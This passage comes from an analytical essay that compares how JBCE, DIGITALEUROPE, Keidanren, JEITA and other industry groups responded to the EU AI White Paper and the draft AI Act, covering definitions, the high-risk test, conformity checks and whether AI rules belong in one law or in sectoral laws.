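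The amendments also postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

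While the EU was negotiating these changes, JBCE's president, Mikihito Saito, co-chaired a working party of the EU-Japan Business Round Table (2026), a forum through which companies advise the two governments. Its recommendations of 16 April 2026 call for predictable regulation without excessive compliance burdens, and ask the EU and Japan to further harmonise their legislation and standards. They also warn that divergent standards can become trade barriers. These requests are consistent with what JBCE wrote about AI in 2020 and 2021, but they concern regulation in general and do not show whether JBCE now prefers AI duties to be in machinery law.

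## How JBCE's positions compared with those of DIGITALEUROPE and others

Industry groups shared most of JBCE's requests. They disagreed more about whether Europe needed a new AI law, and whether AI duties belonged in one law or in the separate laws for cars, machines and medical devices.

The groups commented on the White Paper within a few days of each other in June 2020. Keidanren's *Comments on "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) dates from 10 June. DIGITALEUROPE (2020) replied on 12 June and JEITA (2020), a Japanese association of about 400 electronics and IT companies, on 13 June. JBCE posted its paper on 15 June.

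A year later they were responding to the Commission's draft law. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) published its initial findings on 10 August 2021. BusinessEurope, the confederation of Europe's national business federations, followed with *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) on 27 October. Keidanren's *Opinions on the Proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act* goes through the same draft article by article. For ACEA, the European carmakers' association, the table relies on a summary by 長宗.

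| Group and date | Definition of AI | High-risk test | Duties | Conformity assessment | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBCE, Sept 2020 | Not stated | Clear criteria, agreed with industry | Principles in law, details from industry | Wary of new pre-sale checks; open to lifetime checks | Use it, amend if necessary |
| DIGITALEUROPE, June 2020 | OECD or EU expert group's | Use before sector; likelihood of harm | Tailored to each use | Self-assessment; certify processes | Build on sector law |
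| Keidanren, June 2020 | White Paper's too broad | Too early to define | Guidelines first | Consider self-assessment | Analyse gaps first |
| JEITA, June 2020 | Not stated | Clear; judge the whole system | Guidelines first | Before and after sale | Review it first |
| ACEA, 2020 | Not stated | Risk-based | Not stated | Existing vehicle standards | Add AI to vehicle rules |
| JBCE, 2021 | "Clear" | Not stated | Clear split between provider and user | Not stated | One horizontal framework |
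| DIGITALEUROPE, Aug 2021 | Too wide | Keep the list, make it more precise | Share with users | Fit into existing procedures | Avoid overlap |
| Keidanren, 2021 | Not stated | Narrower, by use | Realistic; share with users | No regular repeats | No excess rules where certification exists |
| BusinessEurope, Oct 2021 | Too broad; use expert group's | Only where the law has a proven gap | Clear and flexible | Internal checks welcome | Consistency with sector law |

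### Definitions, risk and duties

In June 2020 DIGITALEUROPE supported two existing definitions of AI. The OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The Commission's expert group described software that perceives its surroundings through data, reasons about them and chooses the best action towards a complex goal, using either symbolic rules or a learned model.

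A year later DIGITALEUROPE called the draft law's definition of AI too wide, partly because it covered logic-based methods. But the expert group's definition had also covered these, since it included symbolic rules, and the OECD's definition didn't exclude any technique. BusinessEurope still recommended the expert group's text as the narrower alternative. That text is narrower in one respect, because it requires a system to have a complex goal, which would probably exclude camera autofocus.

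Many companies found even that definition too broad. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 408 position papers on the White Paper for the Commission. They compared responses against the expert group's definition because the White Paper had no explicit one. At least 24 business respondents considered it too broad and only five too narrow. JBCE asked for a "clear" definition in 2021 but proposed no wording, so it did not take a side in this dispute.

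DIGITALEUROPE also suggested defining AI as only those techniques that might pose a high risk, for instance because they keep evolving. This would exempt a lot of harmless software, but it confuses what counts as AI with how risky its use is. A fixed program that ranks job applicants can do serious damage without evolving, and a definition based on technique could exclude it from the law before anyone had considered its use.

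DIGITALEUROPE was more specific than JBCE about the high-risk test. It pointed out that the White Paper's second condition was circular, because it defined an application as high-risk if significant risks were likely to arise. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to keep the sector condition but give more weight to the particular use, and to consider the likelihood of harm as well as its severity. It also wanted regulators to weigh the benefits of AI and the disadvantages of not using it.

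These arguments would have helped JBCE defend its view that driver assistance was not high-risk, since braking failures may be rare. I don't think rarity is enough to show that, because rare failures across millions of cars still injure people. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted developers and the organisations using AI to assess the risk, which would leave the estimate to companies with an interest in keeping it low.

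DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to drop "immaterial damages" from the definition of risk, calling the term vague and subjective. Yet its own example of a high-risk system was one that produced worse results for some ethnic groups because its training data was unrepresentative, and much of the harm in such a case is immaterial. By contrast, *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, called for compensation to cover non-material damage too.

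JBCE seems to have been less worried than other groups about the quality of training data. DIGITALEUROPE said that error-free and complete data would be almost impossible to achieve, and that developers sometimes need flawed data to prepare a system for real conditions. Keidanren asked for obligations that companies could realistically meet and verify. 長宗's March 2021 slides listed no concern next to training data, although they included an objection to storing all of it. In the law adopted in 2024, Article 10(3) softened the requirement, so that data must be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

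All four groups in the 2021 rows wanted a better division of duties between providers and users, but their requests differed somewhat. JBCE asked for a clearer division, which would not necessarily reduce the provider's share. Keidanren wanted users to be responsible for misuse that the provider had warned them about. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to let companies allocate responsibilities by contract. That works between two large firms, but a big supplier could push duties onto a small customer that cannot fulfil them, and the people affected by the system have no say in the contract.

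DIGITALEUROPE also objected to putting the CE mark on software, since the mark was meant for physical products. JBCE's summary contains no such objection. JBCE's manufacturers had used the mark for years, while it would have been new to many software companies.

### JBCE's Option 4 and DIGITALEUROPE's combination

In September 2020 JBCE chose the Commission's Option 4, which was any combination of its other options. The same month, according to 長宗, DIGITALEUROPE chose Option 1 with Option 3a/b, which meant industry-led measures plus targeted obligations for specific categories of high-risk use. This combination was also a version of Option 4. CCIA (2020), a trade association for technology companies, backed the main elements of Options 1, 3a and 3b under the heading of Option 4, along with Option 0, which meant no new EU policy.

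JBCE's version of Option 4 combined binding principles for high-risk AI (Option 3b) with details from industry (Option 1). Bitkom (2020), Germany's digital industry association, chose the same two options without calling them Option 4, though it doubted that anyone had shown a general need for new horizontal rules. Under DIGITALEUROPE's plan, which was much like JBCE's, authorities would set requirements as principles, and companies would declare that they met them by following voluntary industry standards. Where no standard existed, the authorities would publish guidance on analysing risk, a fallback that JBCE's plan lacked.

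I see little difference in how strict the two plans were, although DIGITALEUROPE's "3a/b" left room for a law limited to something like remote biometric identification, while JBCE accepted legislation for high-risk AI generally. They differed more over the form of the law. 長宗 reports that DIGITALEUROPE saw no need for a new cross-sector framework because existing laws on medical devices and vehicles could be used instead. JBCE also wanted to use those laws, but it preferred a future-proof framework to sector-specific regulation.

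JBCE and DIGITALEUROPE may not have reached the same positions independently. Both represented large electronics manufacturers, so they may well have had members in common, and a company that belonged to both could have argued for the same text twice. It is unclear how many companies did so in 2020. The simpler explanation is that firms selling similar products had similar interests, which would also explain why Bitkom chose the same options.

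### Whether Japanese industry spoke with one voice

Keidanren and JEITA resisted legislation more than JBCE did. In June 2020 Keidanren called it premature to define and regulate high-risk AI, and JEITA preferred regularly updated guidelines over a new law. Keidanren repeated its view in *Proposal for a legal act of the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) on 10 September, the same day JBCE recommended legislation for high-risk AI.

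Keidanren argued that AI is only a tool and that the risk comes from how people use it. This is a reason to regulate uses instead of the technology. The White Paper already proposed to do that, so the argument does little to support waiting. Keidanren made a better argument in September, when it said that the White Paper's criteria for high-risk AI were still very hard to validate technically. JEITA was less opposed to binding duties than its preference for guidelines suggests. It rated data quality, record-keeping, robustness and human oversight "very important" when asked about mandatory requirements in a future framework.

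The Japanese groups agreed so closely on the details that their views shouldn't count as three separate opinions. Keidanren and JEITA both warned that too much human involvement could impede innovation just as AI was spreading to connected devices, and both said that keeping every data set would be hard to reconcile with privacy rules on deleting personal information. 長宗 made the same two points in March 2021. Some sentences in the two June papers are nearly identical, which suggests shared drafting or a common source.

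Both also opposed compulsory retraining of AI systems inside the EU. Keidanren feared that it would amount to demanding local content or technology transfer from foreign companies. Non-Japanese companies also had an interest in avoiding it. Renda and colleagues record a complaint from the consultation that retraining a global system on European data alone would make it uneconomical and could keep some products out of Europe.

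Once the draft law existed, Keidanren stopped asking for guidelines in place of legislation and asked for changes to particular articles. It asked, for example, whether a baby monitor or a fire detector with an AI camera would be a safety component. It also wanted to remove the requirement for data to reflect the place of use, because the requirement would make it harder to train on uniform global data. On access to source code, it cited the EU-Japan trade agreement, as did DIGITALEUROPE. By then its main disagreement with JBCE had largely gone, since both assumed there would be a law.

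### Checks over a product's lifetime

JBCE was open to a mechanism for checking AI throughout its lifetime, while DIGITALEUROPE wanted to avoid the repeated assessments that the White Paper had suggested. DIGITALEUROPE proposed voluntary certification of a company's processes for developing and running AI, so that each new version of a product would not need its own assessment.

A manufacturer that updates a robot's vision software every month might need twelve checks a year under product-by-product assessment. Under process certification, an auditor would examine how the company tests its updates, and the company could then release them without further approval. This is much cheaper, but a sound testing process can still let through a bad update, which the auditor would not have examined.

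The two positions are compatible as written, because JBCE did not say who should do the checking or whether it should cover the product or the process. JEITA proposed a middle course, requiring a new risk assessment only when a critical change might significantly alter the performance disclosed in earlier tests. That is close to the Commission's 2021 rule on substantial modifications.

Keidanren objected in 2021 to "regular" conformity assessments, arguing that companies improve AI continually through updates and learning. The objection was partly mistaken, because Article 43 required new assessments after substantial modifications, not at fixed intervals. Keidanren's request for a clearer definition of "substantial modification" was better founded, since the number of repeat assessments depended on it. DIGITALEUROPE made the same request.

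### One law or several

Unlike the carmakers, JBCE supported a horizontal framework in 2021. According to 長宗, the carmakers' association, ACEA, wanted the EU to add AI elements to existing vehicle rules, with guidelines if necessary, because the industry already had many standards for checks before and after sale. The medical technology company Philips took the same view of medical device law, which is natural for a company that answers mainly to one regulator.

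The contrast with DIGITALEUROPE, whose members also sold into many sectors, is harder to explain. Timing may explain some of it. In 2020 DIGITALEUROPE wanted to put any AI requirements into existing conformity procedures and leave enforcement to sector regulators. In 2021 it welcomed the proposal for a general law but warned that almost all medical device software might count as high-risk and face duplicate or even conflicting requirements. By then, both associations had accepted a single AI law.

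JBCE and DIGITALEUROPE still disagreed about product law, which JBCE wanted to keep free of AI requirements. DIGITALEUROPE moved toward the opposite position, and by June 2025 its *Digital simplification package* (2025) recommended that the EU integrate AI requirements into sectoral laws. The 2026 amendments followed DIGITALEUROPE's approach for robots.

### Industry and the other respondents

The White Paper consultation drew 1,215 responses. *A European strategy on AI* (Scalzo, 2021), a set of slides by a Commission official, breaks them down into 406 citizens, 352 businesses, 160 civil society groups, 152 academic respondents, 73 public authorities and 72 others. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI, and 31% disagreed. Science|Business reported that the Commission put agreement among businesses at 54.6%.

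That is a smaller majority than one might expect from the industry papers, but the other businesses did not necessarily want wider rules. JEITA, for example, answered "other" because it preferred guidelines to any new law at that stage. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages reflect organised opinion rather than the views of European business as a whole.

The groups differed more over whether to legislate at all. Scalzo reports that 42% of all respondents favoured new legislation and only 3% considered current law fully sufficient. According to 長宗, 56% of civil society groups wanted new legislation, compared with 19% of businesses, and nearly half of those businesses were small or medium-sized. Another 42% of businesses preferred to revise existing law. JBCE's September 2020 position combined new legislation with revisions to existing law, which put it among the industry groups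 more accepting of new legislation.

Opinions on facial recognition were similarly divided. Renda and colleagues found that only one of the 34 business respondents who discussed remote biometric identification in their position papers wanted a ban. NGOs made up almost half of those who wanted one.

長宗 reports that civil society groups found the high-risk class too narrow and wanted it to include automated decision systems. They also wanted bans on more technologies that profile individuals. A simple program that refuses someone a benefit can hurt them as much as a sophisticated one, and a list of risky sectors does little to identify either. EPIC's *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020), from an American privacy group, went furthest, recommending Option 3c, with obligations and enforceable consumer rights for all uses of AI.

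Industry groups had a good argument against uniform duties. Keidanren pointed out that software for saving energy or running a production line often poses no risk to anyone's rights, so holding it to the same criteria would only add costs. Bitkom called Option 3c disproportionate for similar reasons. BEUC wanted consumers to be able to complain to an authority or go to court over any breach of the law. The industry argument is weaker against a right to complain, which costs a company little if its software harms nobody. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act does not create the right to compensation that BEUC requested.
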